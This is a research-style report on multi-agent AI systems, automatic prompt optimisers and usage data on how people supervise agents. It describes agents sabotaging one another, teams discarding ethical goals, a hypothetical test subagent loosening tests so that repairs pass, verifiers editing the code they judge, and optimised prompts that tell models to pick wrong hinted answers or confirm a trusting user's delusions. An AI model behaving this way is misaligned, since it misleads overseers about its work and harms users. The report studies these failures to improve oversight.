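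Agents without a manager can still do well when the work can be split into separate parts. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran separate agents in parallel, each assigned its own part of the code.

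With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the 45 agents in the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), or about ten flaws per million tokens. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories that the separate agents were limited to. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparably cost-effective. The forum group's main advantage was being able to choose where to search. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

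The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. The forum group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the flaws in the core directories, where it found about 133, those directories contain about 233. The two searches together found about 142, which would leave around 90 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches missed flaws independently. But both used the same model, so each was probably more likely to miss a flaw that the other missed, and the real number left could be higher.

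This task did not require agents to rely on each other's work, so Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, some received set roles, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work. The choice of setup made little difference. All the games were bad because they did not run at human speed and their interfaces were baffling.

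In the 80-agent groups, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high acceptance rate and real sharing of code. A person monitoring the acceptance rate would have thought the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents were coordinating well when they were barely working together. The rate also didn't measure whether the game was playable.

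Agents with incompatible goals behaved worst. They often sabotaged one another's work, although some later agreed a truce and asked for a human to intervene.

### When every user has an agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a common way for goals to conflict without anyone intending it. In their simulations, several people share a limited resource, and each has an agent acting for them. The researchers compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator agent that received everyone's requests. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

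| What the users share | One agent for all | One agent per user | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Testing time before a software release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Firmer booking instructions, which raised this to 95% |
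| A group meal order or trip booking | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team | About half as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Adding a leader was the right fix in only some of these cases. In the computing budget case, nobody took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, and agents in larger teams often did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams with any version of the lead did better than leaderless teams, even when the lead could only advise. Leads told to rank jobs by value also outperformed the coordinator for groups of four and eight users, but not for the largest teams.

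Putting a lead in charge made almost no difference in the group orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong and allowed only a lead to check out. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 47% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the orders without changes. Blocking checkout while messages were unread raised this to 73%. The agents had been placing orders before important messages entered their context, and a lead can do that as easily as any other agent.

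In the software release, Opus 5 agents also did about as well without a leader once they knew the order of priority. The leader seems to have helped with the computing budget because it set priorities that were missing, and a written rule can sometimes do the same. This helps the person at the top, who can read a rule more easily than a manager's messages to sixteen agents.

More communication did not reliably help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without messaging and 70% with it, on the runs where the researchers tried both. Teams without messaging could still share information through patients' notes.

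These results may not transfer directly to nested systems, because an orchestrator's subagents usually work for one person, whereas these agents had different users and no common goal. The coordinator was also a single agent that saw every request, so its success supports using fewer agents more than it supports having one agent manage others. But in a test on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, *Org-Agent* (2026) found that a plain single agent lost 4.6 points on a meeting task for each additional user. A design meant for groups reduced the loss to 1.7 points.

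### What reaches the agent at the top

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to measure how accurately orchestrators tell people what their subagents did. The available tests measure only what happens to information as it passes between agents, before the orchestrator reports to a person.

These experiments suggest that agents do not always use the information passed to them. In TeamBench, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The 24% is a lower bound on how much the executor used, since it can follow a requirement without repeating its wording. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order received the special request in at least 94% of team runs, but its working text at checkout included the request in only 47% to 67%. In the clinic scenarios that spread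 a patient's details over several calls, the acting agent had every relevant fact in 57% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, but did not book the patient in time.

Groups of agents also fail to pool what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An orchestrator faces much the same problem when three subagents report success and a fourth mentions a test that it had to change.

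False reports are even harder to catch. In another of Anthropic's tests, one agent made decisions based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. The sources' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Orchestrators, however, often divide work so that subagents do not overlap. In the billing case, only the test subagent looked at the tests, so no other report could have contradicted it.

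Some messages between agents also contain invented details. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its results against human judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Dividing work among agents can leave none of them responsible for an important goal. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. When asked to make a bank's consumer lending more profitable, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team using the same model proposed selling refinanced loans to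 people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in all 12 tasks. In the software tasks, a project manager agent and several coders split up the work, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consulting tasks, agents sometimes ignored colleagues who emailed ethical concerns, or left them out of later conversations. Arranging the team as a hierarchy instead of a flat group made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more, and the gap in ethics was much smaller with the newer Opus 4.5. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed the problem in the teams built on older models.

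### Tasks where coordination helped

Teams of agents can still be useful. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the way agents were organised made a large difference on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents using GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% of them (about 8), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78% (about 18). A simple system tends to settle into one line of reasoning. The phased one explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer, which directly counters the similarity of agents built on one model.

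Large engineering projects can also work. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes agents producing 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, with minimal supervision and about $20,000 in model fees. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, points out that such showcase projects have a simple success criterion that anyone can verify, which most real software lacks. For a compiler, the criterion is whether it translates test programs correctly. The fantasy games had no comparable test, and the agents' output for them was useless.

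How much economic work resembles the compiler task is disputed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that multi-agent systems offer large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context, but believes that most economically relevant tasks can be split this way. It calls the actual share an open problem.

The benefit of using a team also depends on how difficult the task is. In TeamBench, teams beat single agents by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for single agents, but did 7 to 10 points worse on the easiest three-fifths. The average gain across all tasks was half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding a planner and a verifier to every job will therefore often cost a company more and produce slightly worse results.

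### Removing layers

Anthropic now advises many of its business customers to merge their subagents into one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them (*Building agents*, 2026). Companies often build a subagent for each department, so the system copies their organisation chart. In several comparisons at large companies, a single agent frequently produced better work than either subagents or one enormous prompt, and was often cheaper and faster.

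KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the advice, lists some of the reasons. Every hand-over between agents is a summary that loses details, different teams build overlapping subagents, and nobody measures the overall result because each team measures only its own part. One customer's system became about twice as fast after the change. The customers are anonymous and Anthropic sells the product, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, although it agrees with the TeamBench results on easier tasks.

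Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent's context becomes so full that its performance drops, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Anthropic's own research tool, in which a lead agent plans the work and several others search at the same time.

These comparisons measured quality, cost and speed, but not whether a person could supervise the simpler system more easily. It may be easier to supervise because it has fewer hand-overs where information can be lost, and the whole run is in one trace. But that trace is also longer, and people in the Magentic-UI studies missed most of the errors in some tasks even though they had only one agent to follow. It is also harder to know in advance which instructions will apply when an agent loads them during the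 run.

Combining all roles in one agent can also remove a useful boundary between them. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose prompts alone defined the roles with teams whose permissions enforced them. Both passed about the same number of tasks, but verifiers tried to edit the code they were judging 256 times when only a prompt discouraged it and 72 times when permissions prevented it. A company that looked only at task results would see no reason to keep the enforced roles, although they make it much clearer which agent changed what.

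The closest evidence on human supervisors comes from a small part of the same study. Twelve people worked on tasks alone, and in 17 other sessions one person worked with two agents. People working alone took a median of 11 minutes and six recorded actions. Those with agents took a median of 3 minutes and two actions, and approved the work in 16 of the 17 sessions, although the work averaged only 79% of the available marks. Participants could choose their tasks and roles, so the comparison is loose, but the people with agents seem to have checked very little.

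It therefore makes sense to decide separately whether to keep each subagent. A subagent that only gathers material is a good candidate for removal if its findings fit in the main agent's context. A checker is worth keeping separate if it can look up the facts itself but cannot alter them. For the billing repair, one agent could find and correct the charge, and a second could run the original tests and compare the changed files with the person's request, without permission to edit the tests or the files.

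## Experiments on automatically optimised instructions

Every agent in a nested system works from standing instructions. An instruction optimiser rewrites them, and one new line can change how a subagent behaves in every later run. Some optimiser experiments use systems with several linked model calls, so their results apply fairly directly to nested systems. The closest test of whether optimisation teaches agents to cheat uses one model answering one question at a time, so applying its results to nested systems is an extrapolation.

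### How an optimiser rewrites a prompt

DSPy, a programming framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, automates prompt tuning. A developer describes the steps of a program that calls language models and provides examples and a scoring metric. DSPy then searches for prompts that score well. MIPROv2, a later optimiser from the same line of work, searches over both the instructions and the worked examples in a prompt.

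Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added a step in which a language model reads what went wrong before it rewrites anything. GEPA starts with a simple prompt for each model call in the system and then repeats a loop:

1. It picks one of the versions found so far and runs it on a small batch of training examples.
2. It collects the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
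3. A language model reads all this, works out which parts of one prompt helped or hurt, and writes a new version of that prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it unless the average score has risen.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA also tests the new version on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool, with a record of its parent.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score on the validation set. In step 1, it draws from the versions that score highest on at least one validation example, favouring those that do so on many, because a search that always picks the best version so far tends to get stuck. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with this selection method and by 6.1 when it always picked the best version.

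Across six tasks, including competition mathematics and questions that require several documents to answer, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. GEPA also raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, raised Qwen3 8B's average to only 48.9 with 24,000 trial runs per task, about six times as many as GEPA used on average. However, reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, 38 to 32.

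A rewrite can easily pass the test in step 4 by luck. Suppose a batch has ten examples, the agent succeeds on each with a probability of 70%, and the rewrite makes no difference. If the two sets of results are independent, the new version scores higher about 40% of the time. The real chance is lower, because examples that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. The validation set also gives some protection against lucky versions. But GEPA keeps or discards a whole prompt, so a useless line can survive because it was added together with a useful one. The evidence for any given line is therefore only that some version containing it scored well.

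### Whether the gains carry over

Agrawal and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 Mini with the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. The table compares these scores to the ones GPT-4.1 Mini achieved with prompts optimised for it.

| Task | Original prompts | Optimised for Qwen3 8B | Optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
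| Checking claims against documents | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

About three-quarters of the average gain carried over, nearly all of it in the first three tasks. One of GEPA's prompts for the document questions includes an example in which the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the next search should target the region. Advice like that helps almost any model. The instructions GEPA found for mathematics seem to have been more specific to the model.

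Gains can also vanish on new examples of the same task. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different versions produced instructions for Qwen3 8B that scored 28.2 on unseen examples of the instruction-following task, compared with 36.9 for the original prompt. The validation score could not reveal this drop, because GEPA returns the version with the highest validation score and includes the original prompt among the candidates, so the returned version never has a lower validation score than the original. To find out whether an optimiser has helped, a company needs a set of examples that the optimiser never used, even for choosing between versions.

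### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, uses a simpler loop. A person writes the instructions in program.md. An agent edits a single file, which holds the training code for a small language model, and then trains the model for five minutes. The score measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise. The code that calculates the score is in a separate file, which the agent is not supposed to edit.

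Karpathy reported the results in a post on X. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, these changes cut training time by 11%. Critics replied that AI labs have used similar automated searches for years. Those searches mostly vary a model's design and settings at random or by evolutionary rules. Karpathy's agent can write any code in its file, so its changes are harder for a person to anticipate.

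The record is easy to check, though. Karpathy writes in the release post, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, that the agent "accumulates git commits to the training script". Each kept change is a separate entry in version control, so a person can read the 20 kept changes and ignore the roughly 680 that failed.

In autoresearch, a person writes the instructions and the agent changes only code, so it is not strictly an instruction optimiser. But the instructions influence what the agent tries. In a later round, Karpathy edited program.md to tell the agent to look for ideas in another project. The agent then made changes to the model's architecture as well as the usual tuning, and training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. On No Priors, the host Sarah Guo suggested collecting different people's versions of program.md, measuring which led to the most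 improvement, and having a model write a better one. Karpathy agreed that this would work. It would add an instruction optimiser above the existing loop, so a person would no longer write the instructions.

Other people soon used similar loops. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents make about 10,000 runs on a related training task, and the best result needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant to Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Willison reports that Liquid became 53% faster at reading and producing pages. Liquid is closer to the billing case than a small language model is, because faster code is useful only if it still does the right thing. A loop that rewards speed depends on the tests to check this.

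### Notes that agents write for themselves

An optimiser tests each rewrite before keeping it. Many agents also edit their own memory or skill files as they work, recording lessons for later agents to read, usually without testing the changes first. One example is agentic context engineering, a method that Qizheng Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, in which the system keeps adding lessons from its runs to the text it will use next time.

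*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a nested research system from the bank Morgan Stanley, in which a strategist agent proposes experiments and worker agents carry them out. The workers never communicate directly, so lessons from one reach the next only through a shared "playbook". The system updates this playbook after each of the strategist's turns and adds it to the context of every later call. Hogan and colleagues call this a form of "online prompt optimization".

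Hogan and colleagues compared AlphaLab with a baseline, a Karpathy-style loop, on a task that allowed 20 minutes to train a small language model. The loop tried 50 changes, kept three, and reached an error of 1.020. AlphaLab, with the same GPT-5.2 model and the same number of experiments, reached 0.970 but cost about three times as much in model fees. When they ran AlphaLab's experimental phase five times from the same starting point, the errors ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so the worst run only matched the loop.

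Given the same spread, the playbook may not have helped at all, although it shaped what every agent did. A run without it had an error of 0.994, which Hogan and colleagues count as 2.5% worse than the full system, but the five runs with the playbook also averaged 0.994. Skipping the initial study of the data made a larger difference, with an error of 1.091, worse than any of those five runs.

### Supervising a score

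With an optimiser or a research loop in place, a person influences the outcome mainly by choosing the score. Hogan and colleagues consider a correct evaluation the most important property of an autonomous research system, because with a wrong one, "the playbook fills with false knowledge". In their one clear case, a smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, ran 33 experiments without ever calculating the error correctly, and its values ranged from zero to infinity. It identified the problem in its own playbook only after using up the budget. An infinite error is easier to notice than a test suite that passes because an agent has loosened a test.

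AlphaLab has some protection against this. Before the experiments start, one agent builds the evaluation, a second with a fresh context looks for flaws, and a third tests it. During the experiments, a supervisor agent steps in if more than 40% of recent ones fail. It looks for a common cause, edits the background document that every agent reads, and saves the edit in version control so that a person can trace and undo it. The supervisor would catch many crashes, but weakened tests would make it less likely to step in because they reduce the number of visible failures.

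Reviews of an agent also go out of date faster. Optimisers make a few large changes to a prompt, and Agrawal and colleagues found that a single rewrite often brings a large gain. If a company checks 100 of an agent's jobs on Monday and the optimiser installs a new prompt on Tuesday night, the check is weak evidence about Wednesday's jobs, even though the agent's name and model are the same. An AlphaLab campaign takes 12 to 48 hours, so the playbook could change many times between two daily reviews. A review should at least record which version of the instructions it covers.

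### Whether the cheating is written down

Raising a score by exploiting a flaw in it, instead of doing the task well, is known as reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether optimisers teach it and whether a reader can then find it in the prompt. They built three tasks with flawed scores:

- **Exam questions with hints.** Half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and on those questions the score rewarded the hinted answer.
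- **Delusional beliefs.** Simulated users asked about false ideas, such as streetlights that spy on them. The score rewarded agreement, but only with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI uncritically.
- **Word chains.** The model linked two words through common phrases and then had to criticise its own answer. An AI grader read the criticism too, so admitting a flaw could cost points.

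GEPA optimised the prompts of a small open model, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 writing the new versions. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same small model on each task with reinforcement learning.

The optimised prompts were often blunt. In one version of the exam task, the hint was a piece of code that appeared to reveal the answer. The best prompt told the model to pick that answer "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". It scored 0.90, but would have scored 0.38 if only correct answers had counted. Another prompt, which Biddulph shows in the blog post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, sorted users into "The Skeptic", who checks advice with professionals, and "The Believer", who acts on it without review. It told the model to debunk the Skeptic's suspicions and confirm the Believer's.

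An AI judge then looked for the cheat in the optimised prompts and in the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Among models that cheated often, the judge found the cheat more often in the prompts than in the reasoning on all three tasks. The gap was widest for word chains, where, at similar rates of cheating, the judge found the cheat 93% of the time in prompts from optimisers that had been told to look for loopholes, 32% of the time in prompts from an ordinary optimiser, and 1% of the time in the reasoning of the trained models. The 32% comes from a single optimisation run, so it is very uncertain.

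Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which favours the prompts in this comparison. They expect reasoning text to do about as well as the prompts for complicated cheats, such as many in coding. Weakening a test might be simple enough to do without written reasoning, or it might be complicated.

Optimisers taught cheating more readily on some tasks than on others. With the hinted questions, they usually found the trick quickly. On each of the other two tasks, only one of nine ordinary runs produced prompts that made the model cheat more than 60% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that safety training made the models writing the prompts reluctant to suggest cheating, so in most runs they explicitly asked for loopholes. This is encouraging for companies that use such models as optimisers, but in the billing case a single bad line would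 be enough to cause the problem.

### What a reader can miss

A strong practical argument for optimised prompts is that they are quick to review. The prompt with the code hint was 742 characters long, which a person can read in under a minute. It covers every run that uses it, whereas each trace covers only one. Biddulph and Carroll could also shorten prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the shortened prompts usually still described the cheat.

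A prompt that describes a cheat is a fairly good sign that the model will cheat. Depending on the task, 78% to 87% of the prompts in which the judge found the cheat made the model cheat on at least 40% of its opportunities. Most of the false alarms in the exam task came from a version where the prompt told the model to repeat an earlier wrong answer but the user's message told it not to, and the model did not reliably follow the prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's sentence from one such case, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A bad line in a prompt may therefore do little harm until the company switches to a model that follows the prompt more strictly.

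The judge also had a description of the specific cheat, which someone reviewing real instructions often lacks. In a further experiment, Biddulph and Carroll asked another model to delete the cheating instructions from finished prompts. Cheating on the word chains fell from 47% to 25% when the model had a description of the cheat, but only to 43% when it had just the general definition of reward hacking. This was because, with only the general definition, the model left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which reads like a formatting rule out of context. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

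Some prompts cause bad behaviour without describing it. One told the model to be "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model then copied the script's answer more often. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by running GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking text that would lower a score. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions and added some trivia, including that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. An ordinary optimiser does not search for such text, but the case shows that a person can understand every sentence of a prompt and still fail to predict its effect.

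A prompt may also leave out a cheat because the model already does it without being told to. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts did not mention this. If a test subagent already loosens tests without being told to, its instructions could show no sign of it.

A filter inside the optimisation loop that rejects any prompt describing a cheat would favour prompts that cause cheating indirectly, as long as cheating still raised the score. OpenAI's penalty for reasoning about cheating backfired in a similar way. Biddulph and Carroll avoided this problem by deleting lines only after the optimisation had finished.

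### The billing repair with an optimiser

Suppose the company in the billing example runs an optimiser every night on 20 past repair jobs. The score is the share of jobs that end with the whole test suite passing. Under the current instructions, 14 of the 20 pass. Twelve of those are correct repairs, and in the other two the test subagent loosened a test so that it would pass.

The optimiser, the model that rewrites the instructions, finds in the traces that several failed jobs got stuck on a test with a fixed expected value, and that two jobs got past such a test by changing the value. It adds a line to the test subagent's instructions: "If a test still fails after a correct fix, update its expected value to match the new behaviour." In the next trial, 18 of 20 jobs pass, and the optimiser keeps the line. Only 11 of the 18 are correct repairs, but the loop does not check whether repairs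 are correct.

A programmer reviewing the new line might well approve it, since people update tests when the intended behaviour changes. The problem is the phrase "a correct fix", because the test subagent has to judge whether the fix is correct, and the failing test was its best evidence that the fix was wrong.

Several ordinary records would help reveal what had happened.

| Record | What it would show | What it could miss |
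|---|---|---|
| Change history of the standing instructions | The new line and the date it appeared | That the line does harm, or any test-weakening that happens without instructions |
| The optimiser's log of parent versions, example runs and scores | The two jobs with loosened tests that led to the line | Whether the repairs were correct |
| Version control's list of changed files for each job | Jobs with edited tests rising from 2 to 7 | Which of the edits were legitimate |
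| Results of tests that no agent can edit | Correct repairs falling from 12 to 11 while the score rises | Kinds of plan switch that nobody wrote a test for |

The separate tests give the clearest warning because they show the score and the quality of the work moving in opposite directions. The list of changed files is easier to produce, and many companies already have one. Either can help identify the cause only if the trace of each job records which version of the instructions the agents used.

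The company can then delete the line and run the 20 jobs again. If the number of jobs with edited tests falls from seven back to about two, the line was very probably responsible. But deleting it fixes the problem only until the next night, because loosening tests still raises the score and the optimiser can easily find a similar line. For a lasting fix, the company has to change the score, for example by counting a job as done only if it also passes the tests that agents cannot edit. The line would then lower the score from 12 jobs to 11, and the optimiser would discard it.

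## Usage records from deployed agents

The count of edited test files in the billing example is a usage record, data that software stores while people do their ordinary work. Other records show which requests people approved, when they interrupted an agent, and whether anyone commented on a change before it went live. Usage records cover far more people than the experiments do, and those people had real work at stake. But the records contain only actions, so researchers have to infer what people noticed or understood.

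Most of the published records come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it measured. They mainly describe people who instruct coding agents directly, so applying them to someone who oversees an orchestrator is usually an extrapolation.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, calendars and internal messages with 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Agents' working hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026, counting both the agents that staff directed and those that ran by themselves. By August, the directed ("interactive") agents alone worked six hours for every employee hour. The ratio in the research organisation was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic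 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

According to the same summary, interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the figure as the share of session delays that came from waiting for a person. If the figure is a share of session time, its meaning depends on whether the six agent hours include waiting. If they do, agents did about 1.2 hours of work for each employee hour. If they don't, each employee hour corresponds to about 30 hours of open sessions.

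Either way, people were the scarce resource, as the fan-out formula predicts when agents need attention more often than one person can give it. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may matter even less for oversight, since a waiting agent does no damage and each stop gives the person a chance to check its work. A company could cut the 80% sharply by letting agents approve their own next steps. That would look more efficient, but it would remove most of those chances to check the work.

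Staff have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", the work of managing agents. Its share of sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein gives 29% for infrastructure, the highest of any group. Some of this work creates new layers, as when employees build an agent that sorts other agents' requests, write specifications for multi-agent runs, or set one agent to review another's output in a loop. The rising share shows that people are spending more effort on managing agents, but it does not separate checking the agents' work from giving them work to do.

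### How long the output would take to read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the two assumptions, which are 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

An hour of reading therefore covers 20,000 tokens. For each of four groups, the table gives the study's hours, the number of tokens they imply, and how much of the output a person could read in a 40-hour week spent on nothing else.

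| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Implied tokens | Share readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 | All of it |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 | All of it |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 8.5 million | 9% |

Reading the material at 250 words a minute would take 424 hours, but a week has only 168, so an engineer who never slept would get through less than half of it in that time. The estimate may be too low, because 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose. At 100 words a minute, which is more plausible for unfamiliar code, the reading would take 1,060 hours.

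Much of what an agent writes, such as failed searches, discarded drafts and notes on which file to open next, never needs to be read. So it doesn't follow that 91% of the engineers' output misses a check it needed. Suppose the three subagents in the billing repair write 40,000 tokens, of which 300 are changed code and tests. Reading everything would take two hours, but reading the changes, which are the part that matters, would take about a minute.

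The estimate shows that people have to select what they read, and how good the selection needs to be. Careful reading would take about four hours a week if 1% of the engineers' output needed it, and 42 hours, more than a whole working week, if 10% did. Nobody has published a measurement of that percentage. Selecting at random would not work well, because someone who spends five hours a week reading a random sample covers 1.2% of the output and has about a 6% chance of seeing a fault that leaves five independent signs.

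Averages also don't show how the output is distributed among engineers. A few engineers who run large numbers of agents could account for much of the 8.5 million tokens. A typical engineer would then have less to read than the average, and the heaviest users far more.

### What a provider can see of its customers' agents

Anthropic employees are unusual users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a wider view. It analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session from start to finish, and from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.

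The study measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a person interrupted it, a stretch called a turn. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures were soon out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how, by August 2026, the robotics company Nuro was running research agents overnight and reviewing their finished changes in the morning.

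The study estimated that 73% of tool calls on the API had some form of human involvement. This share was 87% for the simplest goals, such as changing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex. People were less involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards. But Claude produced these estimates by reading individual requests, and "involvement" covers anything from approving the action to having set the task.

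The API figures have a more basic limitation for nested systems because Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the study treats every tool call in isolation. If the company in the billing example had built its agents on the API, Anthropic would see a file edit and a test suite run, but would not know that one subagent did both or that an orchestrator had instructed it. An orchestrator's task message can also look much like a person's request, so a classifier could mistake the orchestrator's involvement for a person's.

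The provider with the most data on agents therefore can't count how many of its customers' systems are nested, how many layers they have, or how often a person looks at the layers below the top. The customers could, since their own software starts the subagents, but few publish anything.

A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is an average of fewer than two sessions per person, so the data are useful for describing how people used the tool during that period but of little use for tracking how any one person's supervision changed.

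### From approving to interrupting

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

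This account is reassuring, since someone who steps in at the right moments may supervise better than someone who clicks through prompts. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

Suppose the rise in interruptions came only from the change of strategy, so that people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, and experience only changes how often they choose each approach. If sessions are equally long, the published figures imply interruptions in 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% of turns without it. (With 20% of sessions on automatic approval, that gives 5% overall; with 40%, it gives 9%.) A twentyfold difference is possible, because someone who approves each action can refuse a request instead of interrupting, but it is large enough to suggest that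 something else also changed. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session.

One possible explanation is that experienced users set longer tasks, so each turn is longer and contains more work that could go wrong. If their turns are more than 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, a 9% interruption rate means they interrupt less often per minute of agent work than beginners do.

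The change may also partly reflect which users stay. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, and they may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Claude Code's default settings also required approval of every action, according to the study, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

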